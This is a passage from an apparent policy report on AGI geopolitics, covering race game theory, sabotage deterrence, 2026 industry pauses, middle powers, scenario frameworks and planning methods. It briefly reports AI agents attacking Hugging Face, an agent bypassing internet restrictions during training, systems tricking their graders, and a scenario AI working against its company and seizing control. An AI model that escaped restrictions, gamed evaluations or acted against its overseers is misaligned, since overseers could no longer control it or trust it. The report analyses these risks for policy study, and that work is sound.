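The left side is what a country gains on average by hurrying while its rival is careful. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, this gain is 1.6. Restraint is an equilibrium if c is more than 1.6, but so is mutual racing, as in the simpler game. If hurrying barely improved a country's chances, with x at 0.45, the gain would be only 0.4. Governments could therefore make restraint more attractive by taking the danger more seriously and by narrowing the gap between winning and losing, for example by promising to share the benefits of AGI.

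This model can describe a slowdown but not a halt, because Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI. In their model, cooperating means building it carefully. A halt would require a third outcome in which neither country ever gets A or B, and each country would have to prefer that outcome to its chance of winning.

In another version, the countries choose a speed and keep to it over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Until one does, they earn ordinary profits from AI. Suppose c is 1 in the example above, so hurrying still offers a net gain of 0.6 if AGI arrives, but careful development earns 0.1 more in each round without AGI. Being careful is better if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, but hurrying is better if it is 50 percent. If governments value the prize more than they fear the danger, an agreement would become harder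 to keep as AGI approached.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, the United States and China can also sabotage each other. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round, both choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, each of which makes the competition worse.

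Root and Abraham and colleagues disagree about whether repeated interaction can support restraint. Abraham and colleagues find that it can, because a country that cheats today can expect its rival to stop cooperating tomorrow. As in any repeated prisoner's dilemma, this threat fails if one side might win outright in the next round. Root's model includes new weapons and first strikes that make such a win possible, which may be why repetition doesn't help there. Root does agree with Abraham and colleagues that growing risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI could make cooperation worthwhile.

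### Why a falling power might attack

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational governments can fight a war like the one threatened in Mushroom Cloud Computing even when both would prefer a deal. Scholars call the reason a commitment problem. A rising country can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a declining country may fight while it still has a chance.

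Suppose the United States and China dispute something worth 1. China has a 45 percent chance of winning a war today, but this would drop to 10 percent after the United States builds AGI. China would then have to accept a settlement worth about 0.10. If a war today would do 0.25 of damage to China, attacking is worth 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 on average, which is more than 0.10, so China attacks. If the damage would be 0.50, attacking is worth 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05, and China does better to accept its decline.

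The United States could try to prevent the war by offering China a permanent share of 0.30, which is more than China expects from fighting. But once the United States had AGI, it could take back everything above 0.10, and China knows this. A treaty that promised to share the benefits later would have the same problem. A treaty that stopped AGI would remove it, because the balance of power would no longer be about to change.

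The example assumes China is certain that AGI will ruin its position. If it sees only a 30 percent chance of that, waiting is worth about 0.35 on average, and even the less damaging war is a mistake. Attacking would make sense only if China were more than 71 percent sure. Since experts disagree about when AGI will arrive and what it will do, few leaders are likely to be that confident until AGI is very close.

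Pavel and colleagues compare the scenario to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, when American sanctions were cutting off its oil. They note that China, unlike Japan, has nuclear weapons and depends heavily on world trade. Their other examples are the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. These are weaker precedents, because neither Iraq nor Iran could answer with a nuclear attack. But Iraq illustrates their point that mistaken beliefs can cause wars, since the United States invaded to eliminate weapons that did not exist.

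In his own paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI won't free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Destroying all of a rival's weapons in one strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. A country that feared such a strike could add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or hide small bombs in the attacker's cities. If he is right, China could protect its own territory almost as well even if the United States built AGI first, which gives China a reason to wait.

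Taiwan is more exposed to a shift in the balance of power. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country seize or defend territory that a nuclear rival values less than its own survival. Chinese leaders might therefore feel safe at home but still fear losing their last chance to take the island. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that beliefs about AGI matter more than the facts. He also points out that China might not want to stop American research, because it could plan to copy the results and use them better.

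It's also uncertain whether a war would halt development. Pavel and colleagues assume that a country can block its rival's AI program by controlling key parts of the AI ecosystem, but acknowledge that this might not work. A war over Taiwan would probably cut off most of the world's supply of new advanced chips, but the millions already in data centers would still work. Wars can also speed up research. Fear of a German atomic bomb led the United States to start the Manhattan Project, which finished the bomb after Germany had surrendered. To stop AGI development, a war would have to destroy a large share of the world's computing power or leave the survivors with more urgent uses for it.

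### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a way to restrain the AI race without a treaty or a war. If one country made an aggressive attempt to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could do this in ways ranging from secretly spoiling a training run to physically damaging data centers. Knowing this, no country would try. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

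The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a country has to act before its rival succeeds, and it may have to guess whether a large data center is training a superintelligence or running a chatbot. The damage from sabotage is also temporary. Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium-enriching centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and later had many more. If a sabotaged AI project could recover in six months, its rival would have to keep attacking, and the target would learn from each attack how to defend itself better.

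*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strongest against the idea that sabotage could stop a determined superpower. A country might still be able to delay its rival, and a few months could matter in a close race.

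If sabotage is cheap and secret, it is likely to be constant, as in Root's model, and not to produce the calm that deterrence is supposed to bring. Mueller notes that a government has little reason not to try a very cheap attack, even if it will probably fail. The victim may also be unable to prove who was responsible, which makes it hard to threaten retaliation. Each side would also have reason to suspect the other whenever a training run failed by accident.

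Brundage distinguishes this kind of sabotage from force used to enforce an agreement. If governments first agreed on safety standards and on penalties for violating them, each country would know what to avoid. The penalties could start with losing access to new chips and rise through trade sanctions to military action. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar range, ending in action to disrupt an ASI project. Sabotage might work better as a treaty's last resort than as a substitute for a treaty.

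*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States should aim to survive any outcome of the race instead of trying to win or slow it. To do so, it should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's new weapons. This strategy conflicts with MAIM, which works only if data centers remain vulnerable. But it might make preventive war less likely, because a country that expects to withstand its rival's AGI has less reason to attack before the rival builds it.

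In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps challenges the idea of holding back. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals have, and that a faster, more open race could make the world safer. Her argument applies well to the Corked Bottle, where both countries keep watching for sudden scientific breakthroughs or bursts of growth that might reveal cheating. It applies less to a treaty with reliable inspections, which would reduce the uncertainty without anyone building AGI.

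### The pauses and talks of 2026

In 2026, AI companies began to pause some of their work, but only briefly and on terms they set themselves. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

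In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company responded with a much broader pause in training and testing its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses show that a leading company will stop valuable work when it loses confidence in its own safeguards. They are much weaker evidence of whether it would stop because AI in general was becoming dangerous while its competitors carried on. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This matches the game's prediction for a company that expects others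 to race.

Amodei proposed a slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators could help companies trust each other by giving each some evidence of what the others were doing. Coordinating the speed of progress is harder, because one company that refuses can take customers from all the rest.

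In late September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowing never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. A halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose would need a US government willing to shut down American companies' most ambitious projects.

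On September 25, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement is closer to the 1963 hotline than to the Corked Bottle's treaty, since it set no limit on AI and gave nobody the right to inspect a data center. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake, because a government whose training run failed for no obvious reason could ask its rival about it before deciding that it was under attack.

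## Outcomes that the four categories miss

Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, but Pavel and colleagues define the four end states without reference to what happens to them. They come closest with a fifth end state, "proportional empowerment," in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power relative to everyone else, but they fold it into the first two.

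### When both powers gain

A proportional gain favors neither side. Suppose the United States goes from 30 units of power to 90 and China from 20 to 60, while all other countries together stay at 50. The United States still has 1.5 times as much power as China, but the rest of the world's share of all power has fallen from half to a quarter. An analyst who compared only the two rivals would miss this.

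This outcome is more likely if few actors can build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a 2026 survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. About 46 percent expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected dozens. The majority for dozens came from the oldest respondents. Only 32 percent of those aged 65 or over expected two or three, compared with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49.

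The countries in between are often called middle powers, although *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars haven't agreed on a definition. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) use the term for countries with considerable institutions and industry but no ability to develop frontier AI. France, India, Japan and the United Kingdom fit that description.

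Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) explain in *The AI Divide* why middle powers would worry if the United States and China both gained power. The two countries together have 90 percent of the world's computing power and employ 70 percent of its top machine learning researchers. A middle power can't stockpile AI as it can oil or weapons, because every request to a frontier model needs access to someone's data center. Winter-Levy and Leicht fear that much of the world will end up in "technological vassalage", exposed to the job losses and cybercrime that AI brings but with few of its benefits.

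Access to AI models can disappear quickly. In June 2026, a US export control directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls.

Building AI at home offers only partial protection. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will still depend on American export policy. In July, the European Union invited bids for up to seven large AI data centers, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping to attract at least €20 billion more. Together, these sums are about a twentieth of the $700 billion or more that five American companies may spend in 2026.

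A joint gain could also stop other countries from hedging between the two powers, which works while the powers compete. Malaysia, for example, courts AI investment from both. Hedging fails if each power demands exclusive loyalty, or if they agree to keep AGI to themselves. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Under the draft, countries couldn't combine the partnership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". China had launched its own AI organization a month earlier with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan had joined both groups. Reuters couldn't determine whether Washington would send the letter.

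One reasonable argument against a fifth category is that the 90 percent figure combines two very unequal shares. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, as of May 2025. If computing power turned into national power in those proportions, RAND's first end state would describe the result well enough.

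A joint gain might also be short-lived. AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that once AI automates AI research, the quality of a country's best research AI will drive all its other strategic capabilities. The leader would then pull away from its rival, so a period in which both gained would not be an end state.

Middle powers might gain too. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, points out that the makers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small fraction of the value they create, and that most of what AI needs to be useful, such as factories, is outside the United States. If AI created $10 trillion of value a year, American developers kept $2 trillion, and three-quarters of the rest went to other countries, those countries would receive $6 trillion and the United States $4 trillion.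 But the other countries would receive their share only if they could keep using frontier AI.

Some middle powers have leverage to protect their access. Every advanced chip factory needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korea is a leading maker of the fast memory in AI chips. AI Scenarios expects the superpowers to develop their own supply chains within "a handful of years". That leaves these middle powers with considerable leverage if AGI arrives in 2029 but almost none if it arrives in 2040. Forethought also suggests that middle powers build more robots, batteries and semiconductors, and that those with nuclear weapons keep enough of them to retaliate after a first strike.

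On balance, a joint gain deserves its own category. The imbalance in computing power and the risk that one side pulls away are reasons to think it unlikely or temporary, but Pavel and colleagues didn't choose their scenarios based on likelihood. An Indian or European planner would probably want to divide the category further, because the Netherlands, home to ASML, could do much better than a country with no place in the AI supply chain.

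### AGI without much of a power shift

The four end states also leave out a world in which someone builds AGI but the balance of power hardly changes. This could happen because AGI matters less than people expect, or because it transforms every country equally. If AGI doubled every country's power, their relative power would stay the same, even if daily life changed radically.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". They expected it to transform economies over decades, as electricity did, because organizations have to redesign their work around a new technology and learn to use it safely.

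Pavel and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools raised productivity by 14 percent, and they call such figures "only the tip of the iceberg". If 14 percent were instead close to the whole effect, the United States might gain 14 percent and China 10 percent. An American economy that began 1.5 times as large as China's would then end up about 1.55 times as large. A difference of one percentage point in annual growth would produce the same change in under four years.

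A normal technology can still shift power greatly over time. Steam engines took decades to spread, but they helped make Britain the leading power of the nineteenth century. Someone who expects slow adoption should therefore expect a slow shift, and whether that shift counts as a change in power depends on when it is measured. Pavel and colleagues set no date for their end states. A category for "little change" would need both a date and a threshold, such as a change of less than 10 percent in the ratio of American to Chinese power by 2035. Without a threshold, no outcome would fit the category, because the ratio never stays exactly the same.

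*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes such a world in "Plateau". Developers run out of good training data, AI systems learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. Defense analysts conclude that AI won't give either power a decisive military edge. In one of the two endings, AI is just another useful tool by 2029.

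Events haven't followed that timetable. In the scenario, progress levels off and funding for giant data centers runs out by late 2026, but American companies are spending more than ever, and AI made some of its largest gains in cyber skills in April 2026. This is evidence against an early plateau, but much weaker evidence against the normal technology view, which allows for rapid progress in the laboratory and concerns how long the rest of the economy takes to respond.

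Even AI that stopped short of superintelligence might shift power. AI Scenarios warns that weaker systems might still undermine nuclear deterrence or flood democracies with personalized propaganda. If American and Chinese companies automated much of a middle power's economy, that country would also lose diplomatic leverage. The ratio of American to Chinese power could stay the same throughout, so "little change" between the two might coincide with a large change for everyone else.

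### Power shared by design

RAND's 2023 paper included an international consortium that develops AI together, but the 2025 grid has no equivalent. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, describes four ways in which power could end up shared on purpose:

- **A joint project:** the states with nuclear weapons move all frontier AI development to a single complex of data centers and inspect each other for secret projects. They eventually build a superintelligence that serves all their governments.
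- **A forced concession:** one of these states tries to gain a decisive strategic advantage in secret, but the others find out and pressure it into a joint project.
- **A voluntary surrender:** a state that already has a decisive strategic advantage gives it up and uses its superintelligence to give all humans a roughly equal say in the future.
- **A settlement between equals:** the threat of sabotage keeps the leading states level until they agree on a treaty, which AI systems then enforce.

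RAND's grid would put these outcomes in different categories. If the United States began ahead and a joint project made China its equal, the result would count as an adversary's gain, in the same column as Cold War 2. Yet life in the two worlds would be very different, because Cold War 2 has rival fleets of AI-controlled weapons, which a joint project is supposed to prevent. A project run by the nuclear-armed states could also give them all more power over other countries. India, Pakistan and North Korea would then have a say in the project without Japan, Germany or Brazil having one.

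An end state is supposed to last, so it includes whatever keeps the distribution of power in place. Sharing by design is therefore part of the outcome as well as a route to it. Two countries with equal power under a treaty and regular inspections might stay equal for decades, whereas two that happen to be level in an arms race might not stay equal after the next breakthrough.

A joint project would have to stop its host from seizing the data centers. Forethought mentions putting American data centers somewhere easy to attack, such as in space, as a way to lock in a deal. A government that broke its word could then lose its computing power, but so could one that kept it, if a rival panicked or wanted to cheat first. The settlement between equals relies on AI systems that every side trusts to enforce the treaty. The parties would need to solve alignment, and convince their rivals that they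 had solved it, before the treaty could protect anyone.

More than 80 percent of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey expected AI governance in 2035 to be more fragmented than coherent. The largest group thought a binding multilateral agreement would most likely grow out of a deal between the United States and China, as Brandt and Segal report. Other countries might then have to accept terms the two powers had already settled.

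### Other ways to divide the future

RAND's columns divide the future by outcome, but an analyst can also divide it by circumstances. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, do this in their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. With two possible answers to each question, they get eight possible worlds.

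In World One, superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing. The United States or China could win, both could lose control, or they could agree to hold back, so this world could lead to any of RAND's four end states. World Three is the same except that copying is easy. Superintelligence spreads to rogue states and nonstate actors, which makes this world resemble the Wild Frontier. AI is closest to a normal technology in World Eight, where it is limited, copying is easy and China is not racing. Sullivan and Feldman compare this world to the contest over 5G mobile networks.

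AI Scenarios examines how a race to superintelligence would end without an international agreement to prevent dangerous AI. It finds three outcomes: one superpower dominates the world, a country that is falling behind attacks, or humans lose control. These categories don't distinguish between an American and a Chinese winner. This makes sense for a middle power that allies itself with one side, a strategy that AI Scenarios calls the "Vassal's Wager". The ally would need its patron to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. Even then, the ally could do nothing if the patron stopped respecting its sovereignty.

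*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* also describes three outcomes and gives a probability for each. In the unipolar outcome, one country uses a decisive strategic advantage to control the future. In the multipolar outcome, no country has such an advantage through at least the end of the century. The third outcome is existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or loses power for good. The essay estimates that the leading project has a 2/3 chance of attempting the unipolar outcome and a 1/3 chance of attempting the multipolar one. It gives a unipolar attempt a 1/4 chance of avoiding catastrophe and a multipolar attempt a 3/4 chance.

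| Attempt | Chance of the attempt | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 (about 17%) |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 (25%) |

The remaining 58 percent is catastrophe. These figures are one person's guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If unipolar attempts avoided catastrophe half the time instead of a quarter of the time, the unipolar outcome would rise to 33 percent, ahead of the multipolar one, and catastrophe would fall to 42 percent. The three figures add up to 100 percent, so they assign no probability to a world that never builds superintelligence. The essay describes that outcome as very unlikely and predicts that even a global moratorium would delay superintelligence by at most a few decades.

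AI 2027, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings. They diverge when the leading American company finds evidence that its AI is working against it and has to decide whether to slow down. If it doesn't slow down, AI takes over and humanity dies out. If it does, the United States ends up ahead of its rivals, with a small committee in control of its superintelligence. Because both endings branch from a single story, they cover a much narrower range of outcomes than the other schemes.

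The Centre for Future Generations describes five scenarios, each with two endings. It asks whether AI progress will be fast or gradual and whether one actor or several will lead. The second question is nearly the same as RAND's centralization axis. RAND uses geopolitical results as its other axis, while in the Centre's scenarios those results follow from the events of each story.

| Scheme | What generates its categories | How it treats RAND's end states |
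|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds | The limits of AI, the ease of copying, and China's strategy | Cuts across all four, and adds worlds with limited AI |
| AI Scenarios' three outcomes | How an unrestrained race to superintelligence ends | Merges American and adversary gains; keeps loss of control and war; drops the Wild Frontier and treaties |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Whether one country can dominate, and whether humanity keeps control | Merges American and adversary gains; separates catastrophe from other losses of power; adds shared power; nearly drops the halt |
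| Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios | The speed and centralization of AI development | Adds little change; splits "both lose power" between hackers and companies |
| AI 2027's two endings | Whether the leading American company slows down | Keeps an American gain and the AGI Coup; drops an adversary's gain and the halt |

The more a scheme focuses on superintelligence, the less it tends to distinguish outcomes by which country wins. If the winner could do whatever it liked to everyone else, the important questions would be whether humans stayed in control and how the winner behaved. Whether the United States or China gains power matters more if AI is powerful but limited, because the loser would still have an army, an economy and allies.

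### A division drawn around the United States

RAND's categories group together outcomes that most people would judge very differently. The United States would count as gaining power if AGI cured diseases everywhere while the American economy grew somewhat faster than others, but also if it gained the same share of world power by cutting off every country that refused its terms.

The third column, "both lose power", is even more mixed. It includes the AGI Coup, which could end in human extinction, and the "rise of the rest", which billions of people would welcome.

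Sorting outcomes by national advantage may also influence what governments do. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, warns that seeking national advantage can threaten human survival. He says Washington and Moscow avoided nuclear war because each had a fairly clear picture of the other's intentions and forces. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the United States and China weren't really racing and that American companies used the story of a race to attract resources and push for less regulation.

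If he is right, a chart of American and Chinese gains could encourage the very race it is meant to help officials assess. But half the columns in RAND's chart describe outcomes in which neither country wins, so an official who read all of it would also find good reasons not to race.

One reply to these objections is that Pavel and colleagues wrote for American policymakers, who need to know how American power might change. The scenarios also discuss citizens' welfare where it matters to the story, including the effects of AGI on jobs. Other governments can commission their own studies, and some have. The Centre for Future Generations pays particular attention to the European Union, and the Canadian government co-hosted the exercise behind CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

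Another government couldn't adapt the four categories just by replacing "the United States" with its own name. India regards China as a rival, while the United States is both a partner and a country that could cut off India's access to AI. A gain in American power might therefore help or hurt India, depending on how Washington used it.

The four categories also leave out what happens to US allies, even though Pavel and colleagues want to help prepare "the United States and its allies". Allies share in the gains in the Multilateral Coalition scenario, and the United States hardly needs them in the New '90s scenario, yet both scenarios count as the same end state.

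American officials also want more than relative power. Sullivan and Feldman define success as stronger national security, broad-based prosperity and democratic values, at home and among allies. By that standard, a coup in Washington would be a failure, although it could count as an American gain in RAND's scheme. RAND could account for this by adding to its four columns a separate judgment of how well and how freely people in the United States and elsewhere would live in each scenario.

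## How planners can use the four outcomes

Nobody knows which of the four end states, if any, will come about, but a government can use them to test a plan it already has. It can ask what the plan assumes and where the world might end up if those assumptions are wrong. Assumption-based planning, one of the RAND methods that inspired the grid, offers a procedure for this.

### From assumptions to actions

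Dewar described the procedure in a 1993 report for the US Army. It has five steps:

1. List the plan's important assumptions. An assumption is a claim about the future that the plan relies on, and it is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
2. Find the assumptions that could fail within the period the plan covers, and work out what might make them fail.
3. Choose signposts, either events or thresholds, that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure.
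4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, or more likely to fail if the planners would welcome that.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for the failure of an assumption.

Dewar explains in a later book that repairing an unreliable car before a trip is a shaping action, while arranging to borrow a neighbor's car is a hedging action. Hedging is usually harder to think about because planners have to imagine that their plan has already gone wrong and then write another.

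The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell did something similar in the 1980s. It was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway, which would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35 percent of the region's oil and gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners imagined the Soviet Union opening up to the West, which might end the agreement. They listed the politicians and economists who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev brought to Moscow as his chief economic adviser in 1985.

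A good signpost should be clear and early, but these qualities often conflict. Army planners assumed that American long-range weapons would remain effective. Another country's test of a countermeasure would be a fairly clear warning, years before the countermeasure was in use. A war in which the weapons failed would be a much clearer sign, but it would come too late. Political signposts tend to be less clear. The same planners wondered whether the United Nations might replace the United States as the world's policeman, and found no single event that would settle the question.

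### If AGI stops being expensive

Many American plans assume that AGI will be too expensive for all but a few states and companies. If that assumption is wrong, export controls and treaties will have to cover 30 developers instead of 3, and Cold War 2 could turn into the Wild Frontier.

Analysts could watch several measurable signposts. In the table, the recent estimates are ones discussed earlier, and the thresholds are invented.

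| Signpost | Recent estimate | Threshold for a new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to train a model of a given ability | Falls to a third each year | Falls to a tenth in one year |
| Lag of the best open-weight model behind the best closed ones | 6 to 7 months (October 2026) | Under 3 months for a full year |
| Lag of models that run on a consumer graphics card | A year or less (August 2025) | Under 6 months |
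| Full cost of matching a year-old closed model | Unknown, but the final training run for Kimi K2.5 cost roughly $8 million | Under $10 million |

Planners need more than one signpost. Distillation can let an open model catch up with the leading models even while those remain expensive to develop. Developers can also mislead analysts by advertising only the cost of the final training run. A better test of cost would be whether an independent laboratory could reproduce the model on the advertised budget. Theft needs a separate signpost because someone who steals a model doesn't have to pay to train it.

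The thresholds should depend on how long a response takes. Suppose the first AGI costs $10 billion to train and the government worries about anyone who can spend $100 million. If the cost falls to a third each year, it reaches $100 million after about 4.2 years. If it falls to a tenth each year, it takes only 2 years. A three-year program to secure hospitals and waterworks could safely start a year after the first AGI in the slower case, but would have to start a year before it in the faster case.

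The shaping actions for this assumption include protecting model weights from theft and limiting chip sales. The hedging actions are for a world in which thousands of groups already own AGI. A RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) produced some of them, including monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and improving early warning of disease outbreaks. A country without its own AGI might prefer to shape events in the other direction by helping to make the technology cheap.

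### Why the end states don't fit a decision table

A common way to choose between policies is to make a table with a row for each possible state of the world and a column for each policy. Each cell holds the value of that policy in that state. This works only if the choice of policy doesn't affect which state occurs.

The four end states don't meet this condition. Pavel and colleagues wrote their scenarios partly to show policymakers that present decisions could change the outcome.

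Ignoring how an action changes the odds of each outcome can lead to absurd advice. Suppose a halt to AGI development is worth 10 to a government, no halt is worth 0, and negotiating lowers either value by 1. Negotiating then looks worse whether a halt happens (9 instead of 10) or not (−1 instead of 0), which implies that no government should ever try it. But if negotiating raises the chance of a halt from 5 percent to 50 percent, it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 on average, compared with 0.5 for doing nothing.

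Planners can solve this by using rows that describe facts about the world, such as how much AGI costs to build and whether anyone can control it. Policy can affect even these facts a little. For example, a government that publishes its research makes AGI cheaper to build. But a government can't make an uncontrollable technology controllable just by choosing to build it quickly.

### Choosing by regret

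The next table compares three policies in three such worlds. A sprint means racing to build AGI first. Resilience means continuing development while spending heavily on defenses and backup systems. A negotiated halt means seeking a treaty to stop. The payoffs are invented scores for how well the United States fares overall. The number in parentheses is the regret, or how far a payoff falls short of the best one available in that world.

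| World | Sprint | Resilience | Negotiated halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is costly and controllable | 10 (0) | 6 (4) | 2 (8) |
| AGI is cheap and controllable | 3 (3) | 6 (0) | 0 (6) |
| AGI is uncontrollable | −10 (14) | −5 (9) | 4 (0) |
| Largest regret | 14 | 9 | 8 |

The minimax-regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here it picks the halt, with a largest regret of 8. The rule doesn't need probabilities, which makes it attractive when experts can't agree on them.

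However, this result is sensitive to the assumed payoffs. If better defenses raise resilience's payoff in the uncontrollable world from −5 to −3, its largest regret falls to 7 and resilience becomes the best choice under the rule. The halt's payoff of 4 in that world also depends on the treaty holding. If the treaty has only an even chance of holding and failure is as bad as a sprint, the payoff is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3. Even with its original payoffs, resilience then has a largest regret of 4, compared with 8 for the halt. The best policy could therefore depend on whether inspections are reliable.

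Another flaw in the rule is that removing a policy the government wasn't going to choose can change which of the other two it picks. When resilience's last payoff is −3, its largest regret is 7 and the halt's is 8, so the rule picks resilience. If Congress then rules out a sprint, the best payoff in the costly world drops from 10 to 6. The halt's largest regret falls to 6, while resilience's stays at 7, so the rule now picks the halt.

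Planners can avoid this problem by using rough probabilities. With the original payoffs and the two controllable worlds equally likely, a sprint has the highest average payoff if the chance that AGI is uncontrollable is below about 9 percent. Resilience is best between 9 and 36 percent, and a halt is best above that. Two officials who disagree about policy might find that they agree on the payoffs and disagree only about this chance. They would then at least know what evidence to look for.

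### Rehearsing a crisis

Planners can also learn by watching people make decisions. RAND runs two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI", in which 10 to 16 people play senior American officials advising the president. Girven, a RAND researcher, reports that his team ran 52 sessions in a year, using nine scenarios. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the format. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and presents a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players discuss it, receive worse or unexpected news, and discuss it again. Notetakers record which questions the decisions depended on, what capabilities the players wished they had, and which plans someone should have written beforehand.

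*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the same crisis. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have passed a threshold amounting to AGI and asks for direct government support.

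The players had to decide whether to believe either claim and wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. This need seems more urgent now that AI executives have offered no test when they declared that AGI has arrived. To speed up American companies, players often suggested more investment and looser energy regulations, and some proposed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

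The sharpest disagreement was about first-mover advantage. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting lead favored aggressive action, even if it made a crisis with China more dangerous and meant bypassing normal government procedures, while those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players therefore treated the first two end states and the halt as rival policies, and chose between them largely based on their beliefs about the technology.

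In Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran four times in 2025, a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players didn't know who was responsible. If it was China, they thought the United States should prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If it was an AI system acting on its own, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, and they didn't learn until the second turn that AI agents had carried out the attack. Such an attack is easier to imagine after the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 than it was when RAND ran the exercise.

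These exercises are better at finding missing capabilities than at testing policies. RAND writes the second turn in advance, so the players' first decisions don't determine what happens next, and nobody plays China. The opening also influences the discussion, since a group that begins with news of a Chinese moonshot will naturally talk about beating China. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their list of capabilities isn't exhaustive. RAND plans to look for trends once it has enough runs of each scenario.

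### Strategies that don't depend on winning

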